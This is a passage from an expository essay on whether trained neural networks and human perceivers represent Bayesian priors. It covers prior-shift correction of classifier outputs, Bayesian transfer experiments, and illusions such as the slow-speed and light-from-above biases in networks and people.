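p_old(x | c) = p_old(c | x) p_old(x) / p_old(c)

and the same equation holds for the new conditions. If the pictures within each class are distributed as before, the two left-hand sides are equal, so

p_new(c | x) = [ p_new(c) / p_old(c) ] × p_old(c | x) × [ p_old(x) / p_new(x) ]

The last factor is the same for every class, so we can ignore it, multiply each output by the ratio of the new prior to the old, and divide by the total. For the disc that is brighter at the top, "bump" gets 0.8 × 0.9/0.5 = 1.44 and "dent" gets 0.2 × 0.1/0.5 = 0.04. Dividing by the total, 1.48, gives 0.973 for "bump".

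The correction adds log [ p_new(c) / p_old(c) ] to the logit of each class c, so an engineer can install a new class prior by changing the biases of the output layer. This doesn't show that the old prior was in those biases, because adding the difference between the log priors works wherever in the network the old prior has its effects.

Speech recognition used half of this calculation from around 1990, in systems that combined a neural network with a hidden Markov model, a statistical model of how sounds follow one another. The network estimated the probability of each speech sound given a short stretch of audio, but the Markov model needed the likelihood of the audio given the sound. Engineers divided each output by how common the sound was in the training data:

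p(c | x) / p(c) = p(x | c) / p(x)

The result is called a scaled likelihood because it equals the likelihood multiplied by a factor that is the same for every sound. The Markov model then supplied its own probabilities for sequences of sounds, so the full system had an explicit prior even though the network did not.

The full correction was already well known when Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker (2002), in *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, extended it to cases where nobody knows the new frequencies. One of their examples is a medical study that recruits equal numbers of patients and healthy people. A classifier trained on it has absorbed a prior of 0.5 for the disease, which is far too high for the general population, and the true figure may be unknown. Their procedure estimates it from unlabelled new cases:

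1. Start with the class frequencies of the training set.
2. Correct every output using the current estimate of the new frequencies.
3. Average the corrected outputs over all the new cases, and take the result as the next estimate.
4. Repeat the correction and the averaging until the estimate stops changing.

If 90 per cent of the new discs are bumps, 74 per cent of all the new discs are brighter at the top. The estimated share of bumps starts at 0.5, rises to 0.64, then 0.73, then 0.78, and eventually settles at 0.9.

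Saerens and colleagues tested the procedure on artificial data with a network of ten hidden units, trained on 500 examples of each of two classes. When 10 per cent of the test cases belonged to the first class, the procedure estimated 14.7 per cent and raised accuracy from 90.1 to 93.6 per cent. Using the true frequencies would have given 94.0 per cent. When the classes were equally common in the test set, as in training, the correction made almost no difference (86.9 per cent against 87.0).

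### When the correction fails

The method is still in use. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (2026) includes it among its standard comparisons, and *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks* (2026) describes adjusting logits by log prior ratios as the optimal correction when the new class frequencies are known. It adds that such methods don't handle frequencies that are unknown and keep changing.

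A more common difficulty is that the correction requires outputs that are already posteriors. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) considers most existing classifiers, including deep networks, uncalibrated and recommends calibrating them first. Suppose an overconfident network outputs 0.95 for "bump" where the correct answer is 0.8, and the share of bumps then falls from 0.5 to 0.1. The corrected output is 0.68, which still favours "bump", but it should be 0.31. Changing only the biases cannot fix this, because the logits are also on the wrong scale. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) rejects bias-only correction for this reason.

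We also need to divide by the right old prior, which is the one the network's outputs are consistent with. *Typed Decision Models* points out that for a model used on a task it wasn't trained for, this is an implicit prior that may differ from the class frequencies in its training data. The same paper describes a failure that no choice of prior can fix. Some systems first narrow the labels down to a short list. If the true label isn't on the list, its probability is zero, and multiplying by a ratio of priors leaves it at zero.

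All of this assumes that each class still produces the same distribution of pictures, which isn't true if the lighting changes. *Class and subclass probability re-estimation to adapt a classifier* warns that corrections for class frequencies may fail when that distribution changes too.

### When the light changes

Suppose half the discs are bumps, as they were at first, but light now comes from above with probability 0.2 instead of 0.8. The probability that a disc is a bump lit from above is now 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, and the probability that it is a dent lit from below is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Both look brighter at the top, so the posterior for "bump" given a disc that is brighter at the top should fall from 0.8 to 0.2. But the class frequencies have not changed, so the correction multiplies every output by one and the output for "bump" stays at 0.8.

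Assuming that bumps are rarer can't give the right answer for both pictures. In the equations for the log odds, the shape prior adds the same amount to both, while the light prior is added for one and subtracted for the other. Lowering the odds of a bump from 4 to 1/4 for one picture takes a factor of 1/16. For a disc that is darker at the top, the same factor lowers the probability of a bump from 0.2 to 0.015, when it should rise to 0.8.

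To correct for the light, we need the posterior over shape and light together. For a particular pairing, Bayes' rule is

p(c, l | x) = p(x | c, l) p(c, l) / p(x)

If the way a given shape under a given light produces a picture hasn't changed, p(x | c, l) cancels just as p(x | c) did before. If shape and light are also independent of each other, both before and after the change, the ratio of the joint priors splits into two:

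p_new(c, l | x) ∝ p_old(c, l | x) × [ p_new(c) / p_old(c) ] × [ p_new(l) / p_old(l) ]

Adding up over the light and normalising gives the corrected class output:

p_new(c | x) ∝ [ p_new(c) / p_old(c) ] × Σ p_old(c, l | x) p_new(l) / p_old(l)

where the sum runs over directions of light. For the disc that is brighter at the top, the calculation is short.

| Pairing | Old joint posterior | New light prior / old | Product |
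|---|---|---|---|
| Bump, lit from above | 0.8 | 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25 | 0.2 |
| Dent, lit from below | 0.2 | 0.8 / 0.2 = 4 | 0.8 |
| Either of the others | 0 | 0.25 or 4 | 0 |

The probability of a bump is now 0.2, as it should be.

Reweighting doesn't require shape and lighting to be independent. If bumps tended to be lit from above and dents from below, we could use the ratio of new to old joint priors for each pairing, provided we knew it. But image formation must stay the same, because a new camera or shinier discs would change p(x | c, l) itself. The old prior must also have given some probability to everything that can now happen. A network trained only on discs lit from above would have a posterior of zero for light from below, and reweighting cannot make it positive.

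*Class and subclass probability re-estimation* takes a similar approach. It treats each class as a mixture of unknown subclasses and attributes all the change to shifts in how common those subclasses are. For example, "bumps lit from above" and "bumps lit from below" would be two subclasses of "bump".

The class output alone can't supply the joint posterior. Another disc might appear in a noisy photograph, with a shadow showing that the light comes from above. The noise makes it hard to see which end of the disc is brighter, and the posterior for a bump is again 0.8. This posterior should stay at 0.8 after the change, because the shadow already shows the light's direction. The two pictures have the same class output but need different corrections, so no formula that uses only the class output can provide both.

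Adding a second output for the light would not be enough either. For the plain disc, the network could correctly output 0.8 for "bump" and 0.8 for "above". If we treated the two as independent, reweighting the light would leave the probability of a bump at 0.8. To correct it, we need to know that "bump" goes with "above" and "dent" with "below", which neither output shows.

### Looking for the joint posterior in hidden layers

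This gives us a test of hidden layers. A layer contains what is needed to answer correctly under any new lighting if it represents the joint posterior over shape and light, but not if it represents only the class posterior. We should most expect failure in the last hidden layer, because a classifier with perfect outputs can have identical activations there for the plain disc and the shadowed one.

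We would train a network on pictures of discs with varying amounts of noise and shadow, lit from above 80 per cent of the time, and calculate the joint posterior for each picture. We would then train a probe to predict the four joint probabilities from a layer's activations, using only the old lighting. Finally, we would multiply the probe's predictions by the ratios in the table to get an answer for the new lighting, and compare it with the correct one.

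The test needs comparison probes on raw pixels and on an untrained network, because taking a good result at face value would repeat the readout fallacy. It would be more informative if the network's later layers did the reweighting instead of the researcher. Suppose a probe finds a direction in a layer's activations that tracks the log odds of light from above. The new lighting lowers those odds by a factor of 16, so we shift every picture's activations along that direction to lower the log odds by log 16, or 2.77, and then run the remaining layers.

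For the plain disc, the output for "bump" should fall from 0.8 to 0.2. For the shadowed disc it should barely move, because the evidence for light from above is strong enough to easily outweigh the shift. Changing a code for the class alone would change the output for both pictures or for neither. The variety of pictures is essential because, in a network that had only ever seen plain discs, reversing the sign of one weight would produce the right answers for the new lighting without anything that deserved to be called a belief about light.

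Even a network that handles shape and light jointly is unlikely to do so for every scene cause, because the number of combinations grows so quickly. Maloney and Zhang (2010), in *Decision-theoretic models of visual perception and action*, describe a similar worry about people. By Maloney's earlier estimate, one simple shape-from-shading task had too many possible scenes for a prior over them to be plausibly learned from experience or represented in the brain. They reply that an observer can follow Bayes' rule with an inaccurate prior.

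### Bayesian transfer

Psychologists developed the idea of swapping one part of a Bayesian calculation to test whether people perform such calculations. *Bayesian decision theory as a model of human visual perception* (Maloney and Mamassian, 2009) argues that near-optimal performance is necessary for that claim but weak evidence for it, because a process quite unlike Bayesian inference can also combine perceptual cues almost optimally. The paper proposes transfer as a stronger test. Someone who has learned a prior in one task and a likelihood in another should be able to combine them without practice.

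The task used by Kiryakova, Aston and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian transfer in a complex spatial localization task*, shows what is at stake. Participants guessed the horizontal position of a hidden octopus. They could learn from feedback where it tended to hide, which gave them a prior, and on each trial eight dots scattered around its true position gave them a noisy cue. The best guess is a weighted average of the prior's centre and the centre of the dots, with this weight on the dots:

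weight = prior variance / (prior variance + dot variance / 8)

The experiment had two priors and three amounts of scatter, measured here as standard deviations in per cent of the screen's width. The formula gives these weights:

| Scatter of the dots | Narrow prior (1) | Wide prior (2.5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.18 | 0.58 |

For the first 900 trials, participants saw only the two smaller amounts of scatter. Someone could learn those four weights by trial and error, one for each combination of prior and scatter, and look exactly like a Bayesian observer. When the widest scatter appears, this person has no weights for it and needs more feedback to learn them. Someone who has learned the spread of each prior separately can work out the new weights immediately.

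Experimenters can swap the rewards too. Maloney and Zhang describe an experiment by Hudson and others in which people first practised reaching for a target in a set time. This let them learn how variable their timing was. They then faced four new reward schemes, which gave 5 points for arriving in one time window and deducted 15 for arriving in another. Their timing was close to the best possible, with no obvious sign of gradual learning.

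Sato and Kording (2014), in *How much to trust the senses*, came closest to swapping the prior itself. According to Kiryakova and colleagues' account, participants first learned a narrow or wide prior with both a reliable and an unreliable cue. After 400 trials the prior changed, and for the next 200 trials only one of the cues appeared. Then the other cue returned, without feedback. Participants immediately weighted it differently than before, although they had never practised using it with the new prior.

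This rules out a look-up table with one entry for each pairing, but it doesn't require probabilities. The earlier objection from Lippl and colleagues applies, since a person could make the same guesses by balancing a penalty for distance from the cue against a penalty for unusual places. The objection matters less to the question of where the prior is. If people learn the penalty for unusual places with one cue and use it with another, it is a separate component of their knowledge, whether or not it is a probability. Sato and Kording's result is therefore better evidence for something like an explicit prior than for probabilistic representation.

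Later experiments found weaker transfer. In Kiryakova and colleagues' first experiment, participants did not rely significantly less on the widest scatter than on the medium one. In a second experiment, the researchers told participants that the priors differed in spread. Participants then relied less on the widest scatter, but still gave it far more weight than the formula does. The weights were also too high in a third experiment, where all three amounts of scatter were present from the start, so failure to transfer cannot fully explain the result.

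*Are we really Bayesian?* (Lin, Do and colleagues, 2024) separates the two problems by comparing each person's change in weight with the change predicted from that person's own estimates of the prior and the cue. A score of 0 means no transfer and 1 means optimal transfer. People who had learned two priors one after the other averaged 0.59, and those who had learned them mixed together averaged 0.46, a difference that was not statistically significant. In a second experiment, participants handled a new amount of scatter better when it lay between the amounts they had practised than when it lay outside them. People seem to transfer only part of what a Bayesian would, so a network that transferred imperfectly would not be doing worse than people, the usual standard of comparison.

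### Do trained networks pass?

The equivalent experiment for a vision network would change how often light comes from above, or how often shapes are convex, and compare the network's outputs with the new posterior. None of the studies discussed so far did this with a classifier trained on photographs.

Experiments on simpler networks do not show whether a network can adjust to a new prior. Orhan and Ma reported that their networks passed a "limited form" of Bayesian transfer, but they changed the reliability of the inputs and kept the prior the same. Each input's reliability was also visible in its number of spikes, whereas a new prior cannot be detected from any single picture.

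A frozen classifier therefore always fails the simplest version of the test, because it gives the same output for the same picture even when the lighting in the world has changed. A perfect Bayesian program would also fail if it had no information about the change. Sato and Kording's participants had 200 trials to learn the new prior. A fair test of a network must also supply the new prior, either by editing the network, as in the shift of 2.77, or by training it further.

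Further training has the opposite weakness, because the test is too easy to pass. Given enough labelled discs under the new lighting, any capable network will learn to output 0.2 instead of 0.8, just as it first learned to output 0.8. Following Sato and Kording's design, we should retrain the network on one kind of picture and test it on another. For example, we could teach it the new lighting with sharp pictures in which shadows show where the light comes from, then test it on plain discs.

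One reason to expect ordinary classifiers to fail is that class labels don't provide an objective that depends on how common each kind of lighting is. In a sharp picture, clear shadows show where the light comes from, so the correct class output is the same under the old lighting and the new. A network that already classifies such pictures correctly has almost no loss left to reduce, so cross-entropy training will barely change it. A person looking at the same pictures could notice that the light now usually comes from below, but the network would need an objective that depends on this frequency to learn it.

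Networks can accept new priors when their designers plan for it. *PriorGuide* describes two systems that take a description of the prior as an additional input and learn during training to use many different priors. The network in *Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* gets its prior from a series of example data sets placed before the problem. *Spectra* (2026) adapts a frozen network to a new prior with an exact formula, and it remained accurate on six test problems even when the prior changed a great deal. But that network, like the one in *PriorGuide*, was built to produce a posterior over the unknown quantities themselves, whereas an image classifier produces one only over its labels.

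The closest example in vision is *TAVAE* (2026), a model of the visual cortex based on a variational autoencoder. It learns a new prior for each task and combines it with the decoder's likelihood to obtain new posteriors without retraining the original encoder. An ordinary classifier has no separate component for either the likelihood or the prior.

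## Do trained networks show the biases that Bayesian accounts attribute to priors?

Psychologists can't observe a person's prior directly either, so they infer it from the mistakes people make. If people consistently see faint moving patterns as slower than they are, a Bayesian explanation is that they expect things to move slowly. Some trained networks make the same mistakes, although nobody built a prior into them. They may have learned one, but a network can also make the same mistake without having learned a prior.

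### The slow-speed prior

*Learning what to expect (in visual perception)* (Seriès and Seitz, 2013) describes the expectation that objects are still or slow as one of the best-studied priors in perception. Researchers proposed this prior as a single explanation for a collection of motion illusions. In the simplest, a striped pattern seems to drift more slowly when its contrast is low.

The derivation is short, and Manning, Naecker and colleagues (2023), in *A General Framework for Inferring Bayesian Ideal Observer Models from Psychophysical Data*, give it in full. Suppose an object moves at speed v, and the observer's measurement m equals v plus bell-shaped noise with variance σ². The prior over speed is also bell-shaped, with variance γ² and its centre at zero. This is the earlier rule for estimating a car's speed, with the usual speed set to zero. The slope of the log posterior is zero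 where (m − v)/σ² = v/γ², and solving for v gives

estimate = α m, where α = γ² / (γ² + σ²)

Manning and colleagues call α the shrinkage factor. It lies between 0 and 1, so it always pulls the estimate towards zero. Because the measurements average to the true speed over many trials, the estimates average to α times the true speed.

Low contrast makes the measurement noisier, which raises σ² and lowers α. Here are the results for a pattern moving at 5 degrees of visual angle per second, with a prior standard deviation of 4.

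| Contrast | Noise σ | Shrinkage factor α | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1 | 0.94 | 4.7 |
| Medium | 2 | 0.80 | 4.0 |
| Low | 4 | 0.50 | 2.5 |

The low-contrast pattern would have to move at 9.4 degrees per second to look as fast as the high-contrast one. The observer misjudges this pattern's speed, but no other estimation rule has a smaller average squared error over the speeds that the prior makes likely. This is why supporters of the theory call such illusions optimal.

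The same prior can explain an illusion of direction. When a thin, faint rhombus moves straight to the right, people see it drift diagonally downwards. A single edge shows only the motion at right angles to itself, so it is consistent with many velocities. Only the true velocity fits all the edges when they are sharp, but when they are faint, a slower diagonal velocity fits nearly as well, and the prior makes it the more probable one.

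Bayesian explanations of bias are vulnerable because researchers choose the prior to fit the data. Manning and colleagues warn that a Bayesian model can explain any bias if nothing limits the shape of its prior. Seriès and Seitz describe a stricter method, which estimates each person's prior from the size of their errors and the variability of their answers. The estimated priors gave more probability to high speeds than a bell curve does, and they differed between people. These priors are hard to check against the world because the speeds that reach the eye depend on how people move their bodies, heads and eyes.

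### A network trained on equal speeds

Experimenters can control how common each speed is in a network's training data. In *But Still It Moves*, Rideaux and Welchman (2020) used 200 greyscale photographs to make six-frame sequences in which a 32-by-32-pixel patch moved in one of eight directions at one of eight speeds. They made 1,000 sequences for each of the 64 combinations of direction and speed, so slow motion was no more common than fast. Their network, MotionNet, had one hidden layer and a softmax output with one unit per combination. It classified about 80 per cent of new sequences correctly, compared with 1.6 per cent for guessing.

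MotionNet was then tested on the patterns that mislead people. Its speed estimates for drifting stripes fell as contrast fell, and it misjudged the direction of the faint, thin rhombus as people do. A prior that matched its training speeds would have been flat, so it could not have caused either error.

Rideaux and Welchman traced the speed error to the units' bias terms, which they call offsets to avoid confusion with perceptual biases. When contrast falls, the weighted sums shrink but the offsets stay the same, so the offsets have more influence on the output. Output units for slower speeds had higher offsets (the correlation between speed and offset was −0.99). Offsets in the hidden layer also favoured slow speeds.

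The network had learned this from the photographs. Neighbouring points in a photograph tend to be similar in brightness, so a patch that moves slowly changes little from frame to frame, while a fast one covers more varied parts of the photograph. Contrast measured over a whole sequence therefore rises slightly with speed (correlation 0.19), so low contrast is weak evidence of slow motion. Rideaux and Welchman confirmed this explanation by training new networks on altered sequences.

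| Change to the training sequences | Result |
|---|---|
| More contrast in slow sequences, less in fast ones | Low-contrast patterns judged faster |
| Blurred photographs | Offsets favoured slow speeds more strongly |
| Sharpened photographs | Offsets favoured slow speeds less strongly |
| Twice as many slow sequences as fast | Low-contrast patterns still judged slower |
| Twice as many fast sequences as slow | Low-contrast patterns still judged slower |

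MotionNet's output offsets look exactly like a slow-speed prior, because correcting a classifier for new class frequencies also involves adding constants to its logits. Reading the offsets as log priors would lead to the false conclusion that the network was trained mostly on slow motion.

The offsets reflect which images each speed tends to produce, which is part of the likelihood. Suppose slow and fast sequences are equally common, and 60 per cent of slow ones but 40 per cent of fast ones have low contrast. Given low contrast and nothing else, the posterior for "slow" is 0.6, although its prior is 0.5. Rideaux and Welchman use "prior" more loosely, to mean everything the network has learned about images. They accept that a Bayesian model could describe MotionNet, but object that earlier models specified the wrong source of knowledge.

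The experiment shows that a network can acquire the illusion even when slow speeds are no more common than fast ones, but it does not rule out an effect of slow speeds being more common. A ratio of two to one changes the log odds of "slow" by only 0.69, and the speeds people encounter may be skewed much further towards slow. Some test patterns also had as little as 0.2 per cent of the maximum contrast, and a network trained on ordinary photographs may not behave like an ideal observer at such low contrast.

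Rideaux and Welchman therefore also tested people. Eight observers compared the speeds of two drifting striped patterns. Lowering the contrast of one made it look slower, as expected. In another condition the contrast stayed the same but the speed fluctuated randomly from frame to frame, which made the observers' answers even less consistent than low contrast did. The shrinkage factor depends on the amount of uncertainty, not its cause, so a slow-speed prior should have made the fluctuating patterns look slower by at least as much. The reduction in perceived speed was significantly smaller than at low contrast, and the fluctuating patterns did not look significantly slower than steady ones. Eight people are too few to rule out a small effect, and the argument assumes that the visual system registers the extra uncertainty. Even so, the result counts against a general slow-speed prior in people.

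MotionNet had a second bias that looks like a prior over motion. More of its hidden units preferred horizontal and vertical motion than diagonal motion, although all eight directions were equally common in training. The visual cortex of mice shows the same preference. When Rideaux and Welchman rotated the photographs by 45 degrees, the network's preference switched to diagonals. The original bias came from the many horizontal and vertical edges in the photographs, not from the directions of motion.

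### Illusions of lightness

An older study reached a similar result for shades of grey. The light that reaches the eye from a surface is the product of its reflectance and the illumination. Dark surroundings make dim illumination more probable, so a surface that sends a given amount of light to the eye is more likely to be pale. This would explain why a grey patch looks lighter on a black background than on a white one.

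In *What Are Lightness Illusions and Why Do We See Them?*, Corney and Lotto (2007) trained 50 networks to estimate the reflectance of the central point in artificial scenes. Each network had 400 inputs, one per pixel, and only four hidden units. The scenes consisted of overlapping grey discs under light that varied smoothly across the scene. In a fifth of the scenes, strips of a second, separately lit surface covered part of the first, like branches partly blocking a view.

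On new scenes, the networks' typical error was 0.17. Given a patch with an intensity of 0.5, they overestimated its reflectance by 0.36 on the darkest background and underestimated it by 0.17 on the lightest. People's errors are likewise larger on dark backgrounds than on light ones. The networks also reproduced several related illusions, including the light spots that people see where the dark lines of a grid cross.

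White's illusion is harder to explain because it is the reverse of the ordinary contrast illusion. In a pattern of black and white stripes, a grey segment that replaces part of a white stripe looks darker than an identical segment in a black stripe, even though the black on either side should make it look lighter. Corney and Lotto's networks reproduced this too. A separate group of networks, trained without the second layer of surfaces, showed the ordinary contrast illusion but not White's illusion.

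Corney and Lotto propose that when two layers have separate lighting, only surfaces in the same layer as the target provide information about the light falling on it, and that the networks learned to discount the rest. This explanation depends heavily on the comparison with flat scenes, which the paper mentions only as unpublished data.

Unlike Rideaux and Welchman, Corney and Lotto did not trace the illusions to particular weights or units. They attribute them to the training scenes, and report that a different learning method gave similar results. They also think it highly unlikely that the networks represented depth explicitly, because making the stripes wider or the grey segments taller weakened the illusion without changing the junctions between stripes and segments that would indicate which surface is in front. If they are right, a network can behave as though it assumes separately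 lit layers without representing layers.

### Light from above in larger models

MotionNet and the lightness networks were tiny by current standards, and their makers controlled all their training data. More recent work looks for the same kind of bias in large models trained on huge image collections, where nobody set how often each kind of lighting appears. These models can be compared with people, who also make assumptions about where light comes from. *Effects of Specular Highlights on Perceived Surface Convexity* fitted a prior to people's judgements of shape and found that it peaked almost directly overhead but was broad, about 69 degrees wide at half its height.

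Burden, Prunty and colleagues (2025), in *I Spy With My Model's Eye*, tested three models that answer questions about images. Each picture contained several discs shaded to look like spheres, with one lit from the opposite direction to the others, and the model had to name the quarter of the picture containing the odd sphere. GPT-4o was right 73 per cent of the time when the odd sphere was lit from below and 55 per cent when it was lit from above. People also find the odd sphere more easily when it is lit from below, and the usual explanation is that light from below is surprising. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was also best at finding spheres lit from below, but Llama 3.2 was not.

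Burden and colleagues suggest that models incorporate the usual direction of light into how they represent objects, but their task doesn't require judging shape or light. Discs that are dark at the top may be less common in photographs, and a model that responds strongly to uncommon patterns would find them more easily. The study also used models from 2024 and tried only a few wordings of the question.

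Shape judgments are a more direct test. In *Multistable Shape from Shading Emerges from Patch Diffusion*, Han, Zickler and Nishino (2024) gave several models images that could show either a bulge or a hollow. Marigold and Wonder3D, which both build on the image generator Stable Diffusion, tended to output the shape consistent with light from above, which was a hollow for two of the images. Depth Anything, a model trained on 62 million images to estimate distance, output bulges for the same two images.

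Depth Anything's outputs match what a preference for convex shapes would produce, but two images are too few to establish one. People tend both to prefer convex shapes and to assume that light comes from above, and either tendency can override the other. *Directional Bias in the Perception of Cast Shadows* reports an experiment in which the preference for convex shapes completely overrode the assumption about light.

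Han and colleagues also trained their own model on small patches of rendered objects lit from random directions. They added copies of the patches with bulges and hollows swapped, so neither the lighting nor the shapes in the training data favoured one reading. When they ran the model 100 times on an ambiguous image, some of the resulting shapes bulged and others were hollow. Wonder3D's 100 results covered only one of the two shapes or were close to flat. Wonder3D's bias is more like that of humans, but the model without the bias comes closer to expressing a posterior because its results include both shapes that fit the image.

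*Where Did the Light Come From?* (October 2026) tested 21 current vision-language models and found that they make little use of learned knowledge about light. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, correctly identified whether a visible shadow fell to the left or right 92 per cent of the time, close to the human figure of 98 per cent. But when the shadow was missing and the models had to infer its direction, they stayed near chance. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro beat chance at judging whether a shadow was valid, with 63 per cent. Burden and colleagues tested different models, so the two results don't conflict, but they suggest that an advantage in visual search is a poor guide to whether a model can reason about light in general.

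### Biases that networks lack

Other human biases don't appear in networks, or don't take the form that Bayesian accounts predict. Shrinkage towards a prior is graded, so estimates should move smoothly as the scene or the uncertainty changes. Zhang (2026), in *Anchored, Not Graded*, asked vision-language models for the slant of textured surfaces and found that their answers collapsed onto a few fixed values, such as 0 and 45 degrees, regardless of how detailed the instructions were. These answers show no smooth bias to compare with a Bayesian prediction. But the models answer in words, so their activations might still contain finer estimates.

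*Three-dimensional shape cues affect human and artificial recognition systems differently* reports that shading helps both people and networks recognise objects. It helps people most when they see an object from an unusual angle, where the outline is a poor guide to the shape, but helps networks most with familiar views. The paper interprets this to mean that people use shading to work out an object's three-dimensional structure, while networks match patterns of light and dark to images like those they were trained on.

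The most thorough search for a missing bias concerns objects that look like animals, such as a cow-shaped mug. Parts of the human visual cortex respond to these objects much as they do to real animals. In *A computational deep learning investigation of animacy perception in the human brain*, Duyck, Costantino and colleagues (2024) compared this response with that of AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier trained on ImageNet. They showed AlexNet images of 33 animals, 33 ordinary objects and 33 animal-shaped objects, and measured how similar its outputs were for every pair of images. They then correlated these similarities with two idealised patterns, one that groups the animal-shaped objects with animals and one that groups them with ordinary objects.

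| Network | Match to grouping with animals | Match to grouping with objects |
|---|---|---|
| Standard AlexNet | 0.07 | 0.60 |
| Further training on animals versus objects | 0.03 | 0.53 |
| Further training on faces, bodies and objects | 0.01 | 0.48 |
| Training that favours shape over texture | 0.07 | 0.52 |
| Training on more everyday categories | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| Added feedback connections | 0.09 | 0.60 |
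| CLIP, trained on images with captions | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Further training that labels animal-shaped objects as animals | 0.57 | 0.16 |

Only direct training produced the human pattern. This was partly inevitable, since the researchers trained the network to do exactly what they tested. But the network also grouped new images correctly, and its outputs correlated better with activity in the relevant brain area than the standard network's did (0.18 against 0.08).

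A prior that favours animals could explain the human bias. Seeing animals in training was not enough to give AlexNet the bias, even though about 40 per cent of ImageNet's classes are animals. Duyck and colleagues think people most likely learn it in childhood, when they meet many toy animals. They also consider an evolutionary explanation, in which overlooking a predator is more harmful than mistaking an object for one. The bias would then come from unequal losses, as when the robot treats a disc as a dent even though a bump is more probable. A behavioural bias can therefore come from the prior, the likelihood or the loss, and we may not be able to tell which from the behaviour alone.

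### What a matching bias is evidence for

The slow-speed example shows why we can't infer a stored prior from a bias. Suppose a network has a single weight, which multiplies the measurement m to estimate speed. We train it to minimise squared error on speeds with a standard deviation of 4 and noise with a standard deviation of 2. The best weight is 16 / (16 + 4) = 0.8, so the trained network underestimates speed exactly as a Bayesian observer would.

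Nothing in this network represents the prior. The best weight would also be 0.8 if the standard deviations were 2 for speed and 1 for noise. The weight depends only on their ratio, so neither value can be recovered from it. The network doesn't represent a posterior either. The correct posterior has a standard deviation of about 1.8 in the original case and 0.9 in this one, but the network gives the same estimate in both.

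Any system that learns to do a task well will tend to make the same errors as an ideal observer, whatever its internal workings. If a trained network shows a matching bias, that is therefore good evidence that the training images and the task are enough to produce it. Altering the images, as Rideaux and Welchman did, can show which image properties are responsible. Claims about the network's hidden activations need different evidence.

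### Separating a prior from a learned mapping

One useful check compares the size of a bias with the variability of the answers. If we add fresh noise to the input on every trial, a Bayesian observer's estimates have an average of αv and a standard deviation of ασ. We can get α from the average and then σ from the standard deviation, and use both to work out the prior:

γ² = α σ² / (1 − α)

At the three contrast levels in the earlier table, the estimates have standard deviations of 0.94, 1.6 and 2.0, and each gives γ = 4. If a network's answers gave a different γ at each contrast, no single bell-shaped prior could explain them. A consistent γ would be stronger evidence for such a prior at contrast levels not used in training, because a network could learn a separate correction for each level it was trained on.

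The human experiment with fluctuating speeds suggests another test, similar to the one for source invariance. If we keep contrast constant and add random flicker, a prior over speed should still pull the estimates towards zero, but a learned link between low contrast and slow motion should not. Networks like MotionNet would probably fail this test because they rely on the learned link.

A prior should also be the same from one task to another. Burden and colleagues adapted their search task from a 2007 study by Wendy Adams. The study's title proposes a common light prior for visual search, shape and reflectance. To test whether a network has a common prior, we could rotate shaded discs in small steps and find the lighting direction implied by its classification of them as bumps or dents. We would then do the same for the search task and for estimates of surface colour. If the three directions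 differed, that would suggest the network had learned a separate mapping for each task instead of a shared prior.

Agreement between the three would still not be conclusive, because all three mappings could have learned the same statistics from the same photographs. The decisive experiment would shift the network's activations directly. If one pattern of activations represents the assumption about light, shifting it should rotate the favoured direction by the same angle in all three tasks, including those not used to find the pattern. Swapping in a prior learned elsewhere, as in Bayesian transfer, would test the same thing from outside the network.

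## Must a Bayesian perceiver represent its prior?

According to an old argument, images are ambiguous, so a perceiver can see something definite only by unconsciously inferring it from prior assumptions, such as that light comes from above. Trained networks complicate this argument because they can give nearly correct posteriors for ambiguous inputs even though their designers gave them no prior.

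### The argument from ambiguity

The argument has five premises:

1. Many different scenes fit any one image.
2. People nevertheless see one definite scene.
3. Getting from the image to that scene requires prior knowledge about scenes.
4. Using prior knowledge to reach a conclusion is inference.
5. Inference requires premises that the reasoner represents.

If all five are true, anyone who sees a definite scene represents some prior knowledge about scenes. In the Bayesian version, this knowledge consists of a prior and a likelihood.

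The philosopher Michael Rescorla, in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, traces the idea to Helmholtz, who proposed in 1867 that the visual system uses implicit assumptions to infer what is in front of it. On this view, we see the shaded disc as a bump because we implicitly assume that light comes from overhead. Helmholtz was less sure about the word "inference" than some of his followers were. Kiefer (2017) points out in *Literal Perceptual Inference* that Helmholtz questioned whether the results of perception were conclusions in the ordinary sense. In the twentieth century, the psychologist James Gibson rejected the approach, arguing that the light reaching the eye carries enough information to make inference unnecessary.

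Someone can accept all five premises without accepting the Bayesian version. Colombo, Elkin and Hartmann (2018), in *Being Realist about Bayes, and the Predictive Processing Theory of Mind*, object that perceivers could handle uncertainty in other ways. One alternative, Dempster–Shafer theory, can assign 0.8 to "bump" and leave the other 0.2 uncommitted instead of giving it to "dent". Another uses ranges of probabilities instead of single numbers. Colombo and his co-authors suspect that many researchers choose Bayesian models because statistics and machine learning supply so many tools for them, a practical advantage that isn't evidence about the mind.

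### Priors as built-in biases

The philosopher Nico Orlandi rejects more of the argument, holding in *Bayesian Perception Is Ecological Perception* that the signal from the eyes accounts for most of what Bayesians attribute to priors. A Bayesian account of the disc compares two hypotheses, a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below. But infinitely many scenes fit the image, so something has to narrow them down to these two first. The assumption that light comes from above can't do this, because it concerns no particular kind of object. There may be more specific assumptions about faces, colours and edges, but then something has to select the relevant one. Orlandi concludes that the signal must do the narrowing, since bumps and dents are the usual causes of this pattern of light in our world. Orlandi then suggests that if the signal can reduce infinitely many hypotheses to two, it could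 also reduce two to one.

Orlandi appeals to natural scene statistics instead of stored knowledge. This field measures regularities in large collections of photographs. For example, short edges that point in roughly the same direction usually belong to the same contour. Orlandi thinks this regularity itself explains why people see such edges as one line, and that knowledge of the regularity adds nothing to the explanation. Images would then be ambiguous only in principle or in artificial experiments, and everyday perception would not need prior knowledge.

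This goes too far in the case of the disc. The signal can narrow the possibilities to a bump lit from above and a dent lit from below, but only the fact that light usually comes from above favours the bump. For that fact to affect what someone sees, it must have left some trace in the perceiver. Orlandi can reply that such pictures are rare, and agrees that the world leaves traces in the brain's wiring, so the remaining dispute is whether the trace is an assumption.

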